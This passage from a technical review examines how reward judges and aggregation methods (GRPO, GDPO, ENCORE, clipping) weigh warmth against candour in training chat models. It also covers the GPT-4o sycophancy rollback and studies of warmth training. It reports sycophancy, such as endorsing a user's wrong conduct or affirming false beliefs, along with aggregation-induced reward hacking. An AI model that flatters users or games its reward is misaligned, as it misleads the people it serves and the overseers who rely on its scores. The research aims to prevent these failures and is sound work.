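|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two trained raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen judge with their average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude judge with their average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The AI judges did reasonably well, but the trained raters agreed least about endorsement, which matters most for candour. They rated so few replies that their true agreement could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. An AI judge's endorsement score is therefore only as trustworthy as the human ratings used as the standard, which are fairly unreliable.

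Ordinary readers did much worse than the trained raters. Chi and colleagues asked 94 American adults to rate replies on the same behaviours. Individual readers agreed poorly about Soothe and Reframe and hardly at all about Endorse, which had an agreement score of 0.08. By majority vote, they identified 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked (60%), compared with 86% for soothing behaviours.

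The readers' overall ratings did not reflect the differences either. On a scale from 0 to 4, they gave the friend's replies 2.87 for helpfulness, the therapist's 2.78 and the default ones 2.73, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues had found a clear preference for replies that took the user's side, but those replies took sides openly, whereas the friend's and the therapist's differed only in degree. The readers here were also judging advice to strangers. In a case like this, a developer who collects only overall ratings would learn almost nothing about endorsement, even from raters who do not favour flattery.

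Endorse is still not the opposite of candour. Agreeing with someone who has been treated unfairly is candid, and Chi and colleagues accept that this can be appropriate. A reply that says nothing about the user's conduct would score low on Endorse without being candid. Their rubric records what a reply does, but a candour rubric must also compare that with the facts.

### Criteria that miss endorsement

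Some proposed criteria don't depend on the facts. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* proposes a penalty for echoing the user's mood, which could even favour replies that endorse what the user did. A reply that gravely told the anxious user that the week sounds frightening and that reading the messages was wrong would probably lose points, while one that cheerfully congratulated the user on trusting their instincts probably would not. The paper also warns that a model trained for emotional neutrality could miss acute distress.

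The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model in 2025 with a better but still limited set of criteria. One criterion rewards engaging conversation, including an empathetic tone where the context calls for it. Another rewards an objective tone and the avoidance of "unwarranted flattery". Two stricter rules, almost the same as those in Rubicon's veto, forbid the model from opening with a compliment or explaining why its reply is good.

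These two rules concern wording, so reply A could pass them as easily as the veto. The criterion against flattery could catch it, but only if the judge worked out what praise the facts warranted. Kimi K2 also acted as its own judge, ranking pairs of replies against all the criteria together, with discretion over how to weigh most of them. Moonshot therefore listed engagement and objectivity separately but did not score them separately.

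The developers acknowledge that their rubric may favour confident-sounding replies even to ambiguous questions, because it penalises phrases such as "I might be wrong" and rewards a single clear answer. This is a serious fault for personal conflicts, because the assistant has heard only one side and a candid reply often has to say so.

### What a usable pair of rubrics would say

A candour judge needs a statement of what the facts support, and someone other than the model in training should write it without seeing the reply. For the anxious user, it might read, "The user is at fault for reading private messages for a week without consent, though the partner's side is unknown." Each judge then reads the whole reply in a separate call. The supportiveness judge is instructed to ignore whether the verdict is right, and the candour judge to ignore the tone. With 20 points for each attribute, the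 three replies could score as follows.

| Criterion | Points available | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Supportiveness* | | | | |
| Acknowledges the feelings the user described | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Conveys care for this person | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Neither exaggerates nor dismisses those feelings | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Score from 0 to 1** | | **0.95** | **0.55** | **0.20** |
| *Candour* | | | | |
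| Gives the verdict the facts support | 10 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Says what the user did and whom it affected | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Claims no more certainty than the facts allow | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **Score from 0 to 1** | | **0.15** | **0.50** | **0.95** |

The replies have had these scores from the start. A's remark that anyone so anxious would have looked earns supportiveness points for recognising the anxiety but nothing towards the verdict, because it excuses the act. Neither judge has to decide whether the remark is sympathy or approval. C loses a candour point for ignoring that the partner's side is unknown. If a user had done nothing wrong, the statement of facts would record that, and a reply that invented a fault would lose the same ten points that A loses here. If a message calls for no assessment, the developer should skip the candour rubric, except to penalise false approval.

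Before training, the developer can check the judges by swapping verdicts, as Pulipaka and colleagues did. If A is rewritten to say, just as warmly, that reading the messages was wrong, its supportiveness should stay at about 0.95 and its candour should come close to C's. If its supportiveness fell to 0.80, 0.15 of A's original score was a reward for endorsement. If C is rewritten with kinder wording and the same verdict, its candour should stay at 0.95, and any drop would mean the candour judge was rewarding coldness. The developer should repeat both checks whenever the judge model or the wording of the rubric changes.

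## Does training follow the chosen weights?

Training may favour one attribute heavily even when both scores are sound and their weights are equal. An attribute's *effective weight*, its real influence on training, depends on the chosen weight, but also on how far apart the judge scores good and bad replies, how the algorithm rescales the scores, and which other rewards the developer adds.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

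OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT on several weighted reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory.

OpenAI reports that its offline tests generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. The company launched the update anyway and finished the rollout on 25 April. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions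 late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's "early assessment" is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have made the model more sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably added to the shift. OpenAI's post doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed, because it gives no weights and describes no training run without them.

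The three replies about the partner's private messages can illustrate the suspected mechanism. At equal weights, the blunt reply C leads the flattering reply A by 0.025. Suppose the developer adds a third score for the chance of a thumbs-up, with A scoring 0.9 and C scoring 0.2. A overtakes C once the new score's weight passes about 0.036, even though supportiveness and candour each keep a weight of 0.5.

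### How a judge's scale changes the weights

A judge can shift the balance without any new reward. Fan and colleagues call the gap between a judge's average score for replies that meet a criterion and its average for replies that don't the criterion's *reward gain*. In a weighted sum,

effective weight = assigned weight × reward gain

Gains differ between criteria because some are vaguer or harder for the judge to verify. When a Mistral judge scored replies by its log-odds of answering "yes" rather than "no", the gain averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9 between criteria. A judge can often recognise warmth from the wording alone, but to score candour it has to compare the reply with the facts. Its candour scores may therefore be closer to the middle of the scale.

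Suppose it halves every candour score's distance from 0.5.

| Reply | Supportiveness | Candour, squeezed | Equal-weight reward before | Equal-weight reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (flattering) | 0.95 | 0.325 | 0.550 | 0.638 |
| B (mixed) | 0.55 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| C (blunt) | 0.20 | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.463 |

The judge still ranks the replies correctly on candour, but A now wins and C comes last. The squeeze has the same effect as raising the weight on supportiveness from 0.50 to 0.67. A much smaller squeeze would have been enough, since A overtakes C once the candour scores lose just over 6% of their range. For C to win again with the squeezed scores, the developer would have to set the weight on supportiveness below about 0.35.

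Dividing each criterion's scores by its gain, which seems the obvious remedy, lowered the Mistral judge's share of perfectly ranked groups from 75.30% to 70.26% on one dataset. With a stronger Qwen judge on a harder dataset, the share fell from 36.99% to 21.95%.

Part of the reason is that rescaling also enlarges the judge's errors. If a judge separates good from bad replies by 0.75 on supportiveness and 0.40 on candour, and is typically off by 0.10 on each, rescaling increases those errors to about 0.13 and 0.25. The two criteria then have equal gains, but candour contributes nearly twice as much noise. In the squeezed example, rescaling would be harmless if the judge's errors had shrunk along with the range. A developer needs replies with trustworthy labels to check whether they did.

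Unequal gains widen the correct margin when the better reply meets the high-gain criteria and narrow it when the worse reply does. The Mistral judge ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly in the first case and 86.44% in the second.

Fan and colleagues therefore limit extreme scores instead of equalising the gains. For each prompt, their *Dual-Center Clipping* pools the judge's scores for all replies on all criteria and splits them into a low and a high cluster. It raises any score below the low cluster's median to that median, lowers any score above the high cluster's median to that median, and leaves the rest unchanged. No single criterion can then shift the comparison by more than the distance between the two medians.

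Clipping raised the share of perfectly ranked groups from 75.30% to 77.22% for the Mistral judge on the first dataset, and from 36.99% to 42.12% for the Qwen judge on the harder one. Fan and colleagues also tested clipping in training, using GRPO to train a small Mistral model on writing tasks with three random seeds per method. The model scored 43.3 on a writing test before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores and 52.2 after training on clipped ones.

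Those writing tasks had 31 or 32 criteria each, so the method had many scores to use. With only two attributes, it can fail by giving every reply the same score. Applied to the squeezed scores above, it sets the limits at 0.325 and 0.725, and all three replies get exactly 0.525. This removes A's unearned lead, but it also leaves GRPO with no training signal from the group.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether official importance weights work as intended. One dataset gives hard criteria a weight of 3 and soft ones a weight of 1, and they treated the ranking by official weighted totals as correct. Compared with equal weights, applying the official weights to the judge's scores reproduced that ranking better in only four of ten settings, worse in four, and equally well in two. Weights that a small network learned from labelled examples did better than equal weights in nine of the ten.

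### What GRPO does to a sum of rewards

GRPO adds the weighted scores before dividing by the group's standard deviation. The division rescales the total without changing the balance between the rewards, so the reward that varies more has more influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that if two rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is its own standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little influence. In a worked example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), one of three rewards accounts for about 91% of the total variance.

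Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and a more variable one for readability. Under GRPO, a small Llama model's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In the example they give, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in English.

They then normalised the rewards separately before adding them. Accuracy rose slightly, to 0.66, and readability to 0.69. GPT-4o mini, which took no part in the training, preferred this model's translations to those of the original model 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the GRPO version.

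Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reached nearly the same method from a different complaint. Take two replies and two pass–fail rewards. Under GRPO, a reply that passes on both gets the same advantage over a complete failure as a reply that passes on only one. GDPO converts each reward into a z-score within the group before adding, which makes the first advantage twice the second. For supportiveness and candour, the sum is

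w × z_S + (1 − w) × z_C

A final step rescales these sums across the whole training batch. The table omits this step and shows what each method does to the three replies at equal weights.

| Method and candour scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, original scores | 0.00 | −1.22 | 1.22 |
| GRPO, squeezed scores | 1.32 | −0.23 | −1.09 |
| GDPO, either set of scores | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0.04 |

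Normalisation completely removes the effect of the squeeze, because z-scores stay the same when a judge stretches or shrinks a scale. It also removes C's original lead, which existed only because candour varied slightly more than supportiveness. A is now ahead by about 0.002. B still comes last, because GDPO also maximises a weighted sum and B lies inside the hull.

A near-tie may be the right result when two attributes have equal weights. GRPO turned C's lead of 0.025 into an advantage of 1.22, as if C were clearly better. GDPO's last step compares groups with one another, so a group in which the attributes cancel out has little effect on the policy, while a group in which one reply is better on both attributes affects it more.

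Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. In the tool-use test, a small Qwen model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs, and it used the correct format more often with GDPO. On a hard mathematics test, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and fewer of its answers exceeded the length limit with GDPO. GRPO was slightly ahead on a few other tests with larger models.

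Liu and colleagues also changed the weights directly. Length was much easier to control than correctness, so they kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Under both methods, the share of overlong answers barely changed at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. This fits the theorem that the easier of two rewards dominates, which Li, Woo and colleagues found also holds under per-reward normalisation. When Liu and colleagues gave credit for brevity only to correct answers, each reduction in the weight on length produced more long answers, as expected. A developer who wants the weight on warmth to have its intended effect may therefore need to give credit for warmth only to answers that are candid enough.

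### When normalisation magnifies noise

Per-reward normalisation has the same weakness as equalising the gains. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect gives each reward a weight of w divided by that reward's standard deviation on the prompt. Differences in a score therefore count for more when the score varies less between replies. This hardly matters with pass–fail rewards and four replies per prompt, because the standard deviation can take only two values above zero, and they are similar. It can matter a great deal for supportiveness and candour scores, which are continuous.

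Suppose a user did nothing wrong and three honest replies score 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90 for candour and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for supportiveness. The candour differences are well within a judge's error, but after normalisation the two attributes cancel exactly, so training does not push the policy towards the kindest reply. A developer could avoid this by ignoring differences smaller than the judge's known error, or by dividing by the spread across the whole batch. In Olaleye and colleagues' two-reward test, a method that used batch-level spread reached a slightly lower training reward than GDPO, although they had too few runs to be sure why.

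Correlation between the scores matters too. If both scores are normalised and ρ is their correlation, Olaleye and colleagues' formula for the covariance between the summed advantage and supportiveness is

w + (1 − w) × ρ

The formula for candour swaps w and 1 − w. At w = 0.6, unrelated scores would give 0.6 for supportiveness and 0.4 for candour. For replies A, B and C, ρ is −0.99, and the results are about 0.20 and −0.20. Training then lowers candour, even though candour has 40% of the weight. Any weighted sum behaves this way when the attributes conflict, so a weight of 0.4 does not guarantee candour that share.

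Olaleye and colleagues tried removing the correlation between rewards before adding them. This raised the training reward by almost 4% in tests with three or four rewards, but didn't improve accuracy on new problems. In a mathematics test with two nearly identical rewards, the method gave the reward with the smaller chosen weight a negative weight, and the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

### Giving less weight to scattered ratings

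Another proposal is to trust some criteria less than others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a Llama model rate replies on ten safety rules, such as respect for privacy and avoidance of discrimination. They calculated the *entropy* of each rule's ratings, which is zero if every reply gets the same rating and highest if the ratings are spread evenly over the scale. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the reply that people had preferred. The correlation was between −0.84 and −0.96, depending on the dataset. ENCORE therefore sets the weights by

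weight of a rule ∝ e^(−H/τ)

where H is the rule's entropy and τ, usually 2, controls how strongly entropy counts. On the safety questions in RewardBench, a reward model with these weights chose the better reply 88.5% of the time. The same model scored 85.5% with equal weights and 86.0% with a learned gating network.

The method could be bad for candour. Suppose that on a five-point scale a judge gives 80% of replies a 4 for supportiveness and the rest a 5, but spreads its candour ratings evenly from 1 to 5. With natural logarithms, the entropies are about 0.50 for supportiveness and 1.61 for candour. The weight on supportiveness is then 0.64, well above the 0.516 at which A starts to beat C on the original scores. Yet the candour ratings may be spread out because the replies really differ in candour. Taken literally, the formula would give its largest weight to a criterion on which every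 reply scored the same.

ENCORE measures how widely one judge's ratings spread over a whole dataset, not how much raters disagree about the same reply. If a developer pooled ratings from several people, disagreement would usually widen the spread and lower the weight. Candour would probably lose the most weight, because the trained raters in Chi and colleagues' study agreed far less about endorsement than about soothing. Users who were at fault would then get less honest replies because honesty is hard to score. This disagreement is a better reason to write clearer statements of the facts, or to have more people rate each reply, than to give candour less weight.

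The test of accuracy is also doubtful for candour. Li, Chen and colleagues counted a rule as accurate if it predicted which reply people preferred. That seems reasonable for safety rules, but where voters like being told they were right, a good candour score will predict their votes badly. They also prove that if a rule doesn't rate the preferred replies higher, fitting the weights to votes leaves it with a weight near zero. Even a perfectly accurate candour score could therefore end up with almost no weight in a dataset where voters are evenly split on flattery.

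### What a developer can log

The total reward is a poor guide to any of these problems. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mathematics experiment in which accuracy, format and length had equal weights. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. A developer should plot supportiveness and candour separately, and also plot candour for users who were at fault, since honest reassurance of blameless users can hide a decline in candour towards those at fault.

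Yuan and colleagues track each reward's average, variability and recent progress, and automatically raise the weight of rewards that lag, fluctuate or stall. A small Qwen model's average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with this method. For candour, it may be safer to use the three statistics as warnings than to let them set the weights. A noisy candour judge would make the candour score fluctuate. This method would then give the score more weight and ENCORE would probably give it less, but neither change would fix the judge.

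The most direct measure of effective weight is the correlation between each attribute's score and the advantage the algorithm finally uses, which takes almost no compute to calculate. In the running example under GRPO, narrowing the spread of the candour scores moves candour's correlation with the advantage from 0.56 to −0.97, while its assigned weight stays at 0.5. A single group of replies is too small to judge by, but a steady fall over many prompts would show that candour was losing influence before the model's replies had changed much. The spread of each score within a group is also worth logging, because as it shrinks, the attribute loses influence under GRPO, while GDPO magnifies small differences.

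Reply length and distance from the starting model can reveal a collapse that doesn't show in the scores. In an early version of their experiment on sycophancy, Mohsin and colleagues found that the model drifted into short, hedging replies that all scored alike. By step 400 the average reply was under 60 tokens, and the usual measure of distance from the starting model had jumped to 0.74. They stopped the collapse by training first on good examples and strengthening the penalty for drifting. A model that learns to avoid giving verdicts might show the same pattern.

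All of these logs depend on the judge used in training, so a developer also needs a test that is not used to compute the reward. One option is a fixed set of questions from users known to be at fault. A different judge or human readers would count how often the model tells these users they were not at fault. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy in its release process when it launched the GPT-4o update. After rolling the update back, it began adding sycophancy evaluations to that process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B test results are good.

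## Does training for warmth reduce honesty?

The choice of rule for combining supportiveness and candour scores matters more when the two conflict more often. If a model can become warmer without becoming less honest, training will often produce replies that do well on both, and any sensible rule will favour them. But if warmth itself makes a model less honest, every developer who trains for warmth faces the trade-off, including those who don't score candour.

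Two teams have tested whether training for warmth reduces honesty, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions. Their main tests measured factual accuracy, agreement with users' opinions, and honesty when a prompt pushes for a falsehood. These tests did not measure candour about a user's own conduct, so the results apply to it only partly.

### Five models trained to sound warmer

People often soften hard truths to seem kind, and language models learn from what people write. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) therefore expected warmer models to be less accurate. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had made public and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, ranging from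 an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o.

The researchers asked each model questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, before and after warmth training. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across these tasks. The warm models' error rates were higher on every task, by between 4.9 percentage points (general knowledge) and 8.6 points (medicine). The abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, but the average on plain questions was 7.4, so the higher figures must come from particular models and conditions.

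The team also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| Added to the question | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap. In its summary of the work, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives an example of the errors. Most models will call the claim that coughing prevents heart attacks a hoax, but a warm one might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

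According to Ibrahim and colleagues, warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. Warm models made about 11 points more errors when the user expressed a false belief, but they already made about 7 points more when the user expressed no belief, so sycophancy accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points. The paper also briefly mentions its result closest to candour, early evidence that warm models affirmed users more in personal-advice scenarios where they should not have.

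Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the team checked other explanations. Scores for broad knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on knowledge. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 7.0 points.

The most important check was *cold fine-tuning*, in which the team trained three of the models on the same conversations but with direct, concise and unemotional replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had run this control on only two models when they first reported the work in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less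 reliable*.

### The same conversations without the warmth

Letian Shi, Kanwal Mehreen and colleagues dispute the conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They suspect the cause is *distribution shift*, meaning that fine-tuning on long, casual chats may weaken a model's ability to answer short factual questions, whatever the tone of the chats. Testing this requires fine-tuning a model on the same conversations without changing their tone.

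The researchers rebuilt the dataset at about ten times its original size, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. One kept the original replies, and another made every reply warm. The third, "adaptive" version was direct for factual and technical requests, firm when correcting users, professional on high-stakes topics and warm for emotional messages. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version.

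The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on three of the eleven tests. The honesty test compares a model's answer to a plain question with its output under pressure, such as an instruction to write an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax.

| Model and test | Before | Original replies | Warm replies | Adaptive replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
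| Llama, general knowledge | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Llama, honesty | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3, mathematics | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3, general knowledge | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3, honesty | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek, mathematics | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek, general knowledge | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek, honesty | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

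Training on the original replies lowered scores about as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. After this training, the DeepSeek model's mathematics score fell by 0.27, and the three models' average scores fell by 5 to 7 points on general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine, close to the losses that Ibrahim and colleagues attributed to warmth. Warm rewriting changed those three averages by little more than a point at most, and the warm models scored 8 points higher on honesty than the models trained on the original replies.

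### What the two controls rule out

Cold fine-tuning did not cause the damage that warm fine-tuning did, which suggests that the conversations alone were not responsible. But cold replies are also concise and direct, which may help a model answer factual questions and so hide some damage from the conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. Their control compares warm training with cold training, so it does not show how warm training compares with neutral training.

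Shi and colleagues' control has a different weakness. Their neutral replies are ChatGPT's original text, but a language model rewrote the warm ones. If the rewriting also made the replies clearer or more accurate, that improvement could have hidden real harm from the warmth.

Also, no model was tested with both controls. Ibrahim and colleagues ran theirs on models with 32 billion parameters or more, while Shi and colleagues used only small models, which may forget more easily. Shi and colleagues also trained with almost five times as many total passes over a conversation and twice the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models. Forgetting could therefore explain most of the loss in Shi and colleagues' study but little of it in Ibrahim and colleagues' study.

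The test formats also differ. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about misconceptions and medicine, while Ibrahim and colleagues had models answer in their own words. Warmth may do more harm in free text, where a model can hedge, reassure or half-agree. Ibrahim and colleagues' results fit this, because their warm models did about as well as the originals on the multiple-choice knowledge test, with one exception.

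### Matching tone to the task

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues reduced the mismatch between training and testing by gathering 4,803 prompts from sources close to their tests. GPT-4o then wrote two sets of replies. One set was warm throughout. The other was direct for mathematics, logic and law; firm for prompts that invite sycophancy; professional for medicine and safety; and warm for mental health.

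They also measured sycophancy by showing the model a user profile that expresses a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then having it choose an answer to a related question. The *non-sycophantic rate* is the share of answers that differ from the user's view.

| Model and measure | Before | All warm | Tone by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3, honesty | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
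| DeepSeek, honesty | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Llama, non-sycophantic rate | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.096 |
| Qwen3, non-sycophantic rate | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.079 |
| DeepSeek, non-sycophantic rate | 0.043 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

General knowledge and mathematics changed by no more than 4 points in any of these models, which supports the view that mismatched data caused much of the earlier damage. But honesty fell by 9 to 23 points in all three models when every reply was warm, and it was 7 to 29 points higher when the tone fitted the subject. Both sets of replies came from the same prompts and the same writer, so comparing them avoids the weakness of the neutral control. This is decent evidence that warmth applied everywhere can make a model less honest, and it comes from the paper that defends empathy.

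But the experiment had no neutral version, and a firm reply to a sycophantic prompt probably differs from a warm one in content as well as tone. The tone-by-subject models may have become more honest because their training data contained more outright corrections. They lost little empathy. On a set of mental-health questions scored from 1 to 5 by an AI judge, they came within 0.06 points of the all-warm models for Llama and DeepSeek and scored higher than the all-warm model for Qwen3.

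Sycophancy stayed very high. Even at the best rate in the table, 0.096, Llama picked the user's view about 90% of the time. Many of these questions have no correct answer, so agreeing is not always an error, but agreement this consistent cannot come from weighing each question on its merits.

Instructions improved Llama more than fine-tuning did. A prompt that put accuracy first and warmth second raised its non-sycophantic rate from 0.037 to 0.228, its honesty from 0.50 to 0.85 and its empathy score from 3.47 to 3.78. All three also rose in GPT-4o-mini. The baseline prompt had banned emotional language, which made it easier to raise empathy. Still, a model can improve on both honesty and warmth at once when its instructions rank them.

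### Emotional questions, and how to measure empathy

A user in distress may also have a factual question. Shi and colleagues built a benchmark, EmoFact, by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after 1,664 ordinary questions. They ran it on the original, all-warm and tone-by-subject versions of Llama and DeepSeek.

The emotional sentence raised honesty scores by 5 to 24 points in all six models but lowered medical reasoning scores in five. The original Llama's medical reasoning score fell the most, from 0.43 to 0.29, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. That model scored 0.42 when the emotional sentence came before the question and 0.17 when it came after.

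Ibrahim and colleagues found that sadness widened the gap between warm and original models. EmoFact shows little sign that emotion in general widens it. All-warm Llama scored 7 points lower than the original on honesty with plain prompts and 9 points lower with emotional ones. DeepSeek's all-warm version scored 10 points lower than its original with both kinds of prompt.

Shi and colleagues also question how researchers measure warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues tracked it with a formula that compares how likely a text is to follow "My friend said" versus "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues had people rate replies for empathy, then checked whether automatic measures ranked pairs of replies the same way. The formula did so only 31% of the time. It did worst when one reply was short and neutral, often scoring that reply above the empathetic one. This is a fair criticism of the formula as a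 measure of empathy, particularly since the warm models wrote shorter replies. But Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate their models' replies, and the raters found the warm models warmer.

Better measures exist, but they are still weak on fine distinctions. Shi and colleagues trained evaluators on about 45,000 texts with human empathy ratings. Overall, the best one ranked pairs of replies as people did 78% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o and slightly less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (80%). When the two replies had similar length and content and differed mainly in tone, all three matched people's rankings only 57% to 60% of the time. A developer who scores supportiveness this way can reward clear differences in warmth, but the score is unreliable for small ones.

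The version trained on all-warm replies scored highest on these measures in 17 of 18 comparisons across three models and six evaluators, while matching tone to the subject sometimes lowered the scores. Developers who want the honesty gains of a varied tone may therefore have to accept a smaller gain in empathy.

### Training on empathy as a reward

Both teams' main experiments used fine-tuning on written examples, which has no aggregation rule. Shi and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with an existing reward called PERM. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, have the model write a short analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. A judge gives three empathy scores. *Resonation* measures how well the analysis grasps what the user feels and why, *expression* measures how warm and natural the reply sounds, and *reception* estimates how the user would feel on reading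 it. The reward combines them by the harmonic mean and subtracts two penalties:

empathy = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

R = empathy − 0.5 × (1 − quality) − 0.001 × (tokens beyond 768)

The quality score gives equal credit for usefulness, clarity, concision, neutrality and accuracy. Wang, Zheng and colleagues added it to stop the model from performing empathy at the expense of substance. Without it, their model scored higher for warmth but lower for emotional intelligence overall (64.9 against 66.6 out of 100). They describe replies from models trained with little or no weight on the quality score as fawning. Too much weight made the model learn empathy more slowly.

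Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this reward and GRPO, using 3,000 prompts and a small open model as the judge.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, from 1 to 5 | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| General knowledge | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Honesty | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Non-sycophantic rate | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Medical knowledge | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Empathy rose while general knowledge and honesty fell. The result is suggestive at best, because it comes from a single run on one model. The honesty test has 125 questions, so a fall of 0.06 is seven or eight questions and could be due to chance. The knowledge test requires an exact match with the reference answer, so a change in phrasing could also have lowered that score. The experiment had no comparison run with a reward unrelated to empathy, so it is open to the objection that Shi and colleagues raise against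 others.

Such a loss would be unsurprising given the formula. The harmonic mean stops a model from neglecting one kind of empathy, but all three of its inputs measure supportiveness. Accuracy enters only through the quality score, where it counts for a fifth, and the penalty halves that weight. A completely inaccurate reply therefore loses 0.10 on that criterion compared with a perfectly accurate one, while the empathy term can range from almost 0 to 1. The judge also has no reference answer to check the reply against.

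Using a harmonic mean to reward balanced empathy scores can put honest replies at a greater disadvantage. Suppose the anxious user who read a partner's messages hopes to hear that it was fine. Reply A says they did nothing wrong and scores 0.75 for resonation and 1 for both expression and reception. Another reply is just as warm but says that reading the messages was wrong. It gets the same scores except for reception, which drops to 0.25 because the judge predicts that the user will be disappointed. A simple average would give the two replies 0.92 and 0.67, whereas the harmonic mean gives 0.90 and 0.47. Giving the honest reply full marks for accuracy and A none would recover only 0.10 of that larger gap. The neutrality criterion might also count against the honest reply, because it penalises excessive value judgements.

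A rule that rewards the weakest attribute therefore protects candour only if candour is one of the attributes scored. Later work on empathy uses the same kind of inputs. *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) also takes a harmonic mean over dimensions of empathy, with criteria that adapt to each user. Huang, Han and colleagues vary the weights from turn to turn, but only across three kinds of empathy.

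### Rewarding correctness as well

Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy jointly, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Shi and colleagues also suggest jointly rewarding empathy and correctness, which they list as future work along with penalties for false agreement. Their paper dates from October 2026, and no follow-up testing the idea seems to have appeared yet.

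At least one large model has already been trained in a similar way. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model of that name, describes reinforcement learning with separate goals for basic correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks. The developers call correctness a prerequisite for the rest, since a reply with factual errors can mislead users however polished it is. This suggests that a reply must be correct before its other scores count, but the report gives no formula for combining the scores, so correctness may just have a large weight. The report also doesn't compare the model with one trained without the correctness goal, so it doesn't show whether that goal prevented a loss of honesty.

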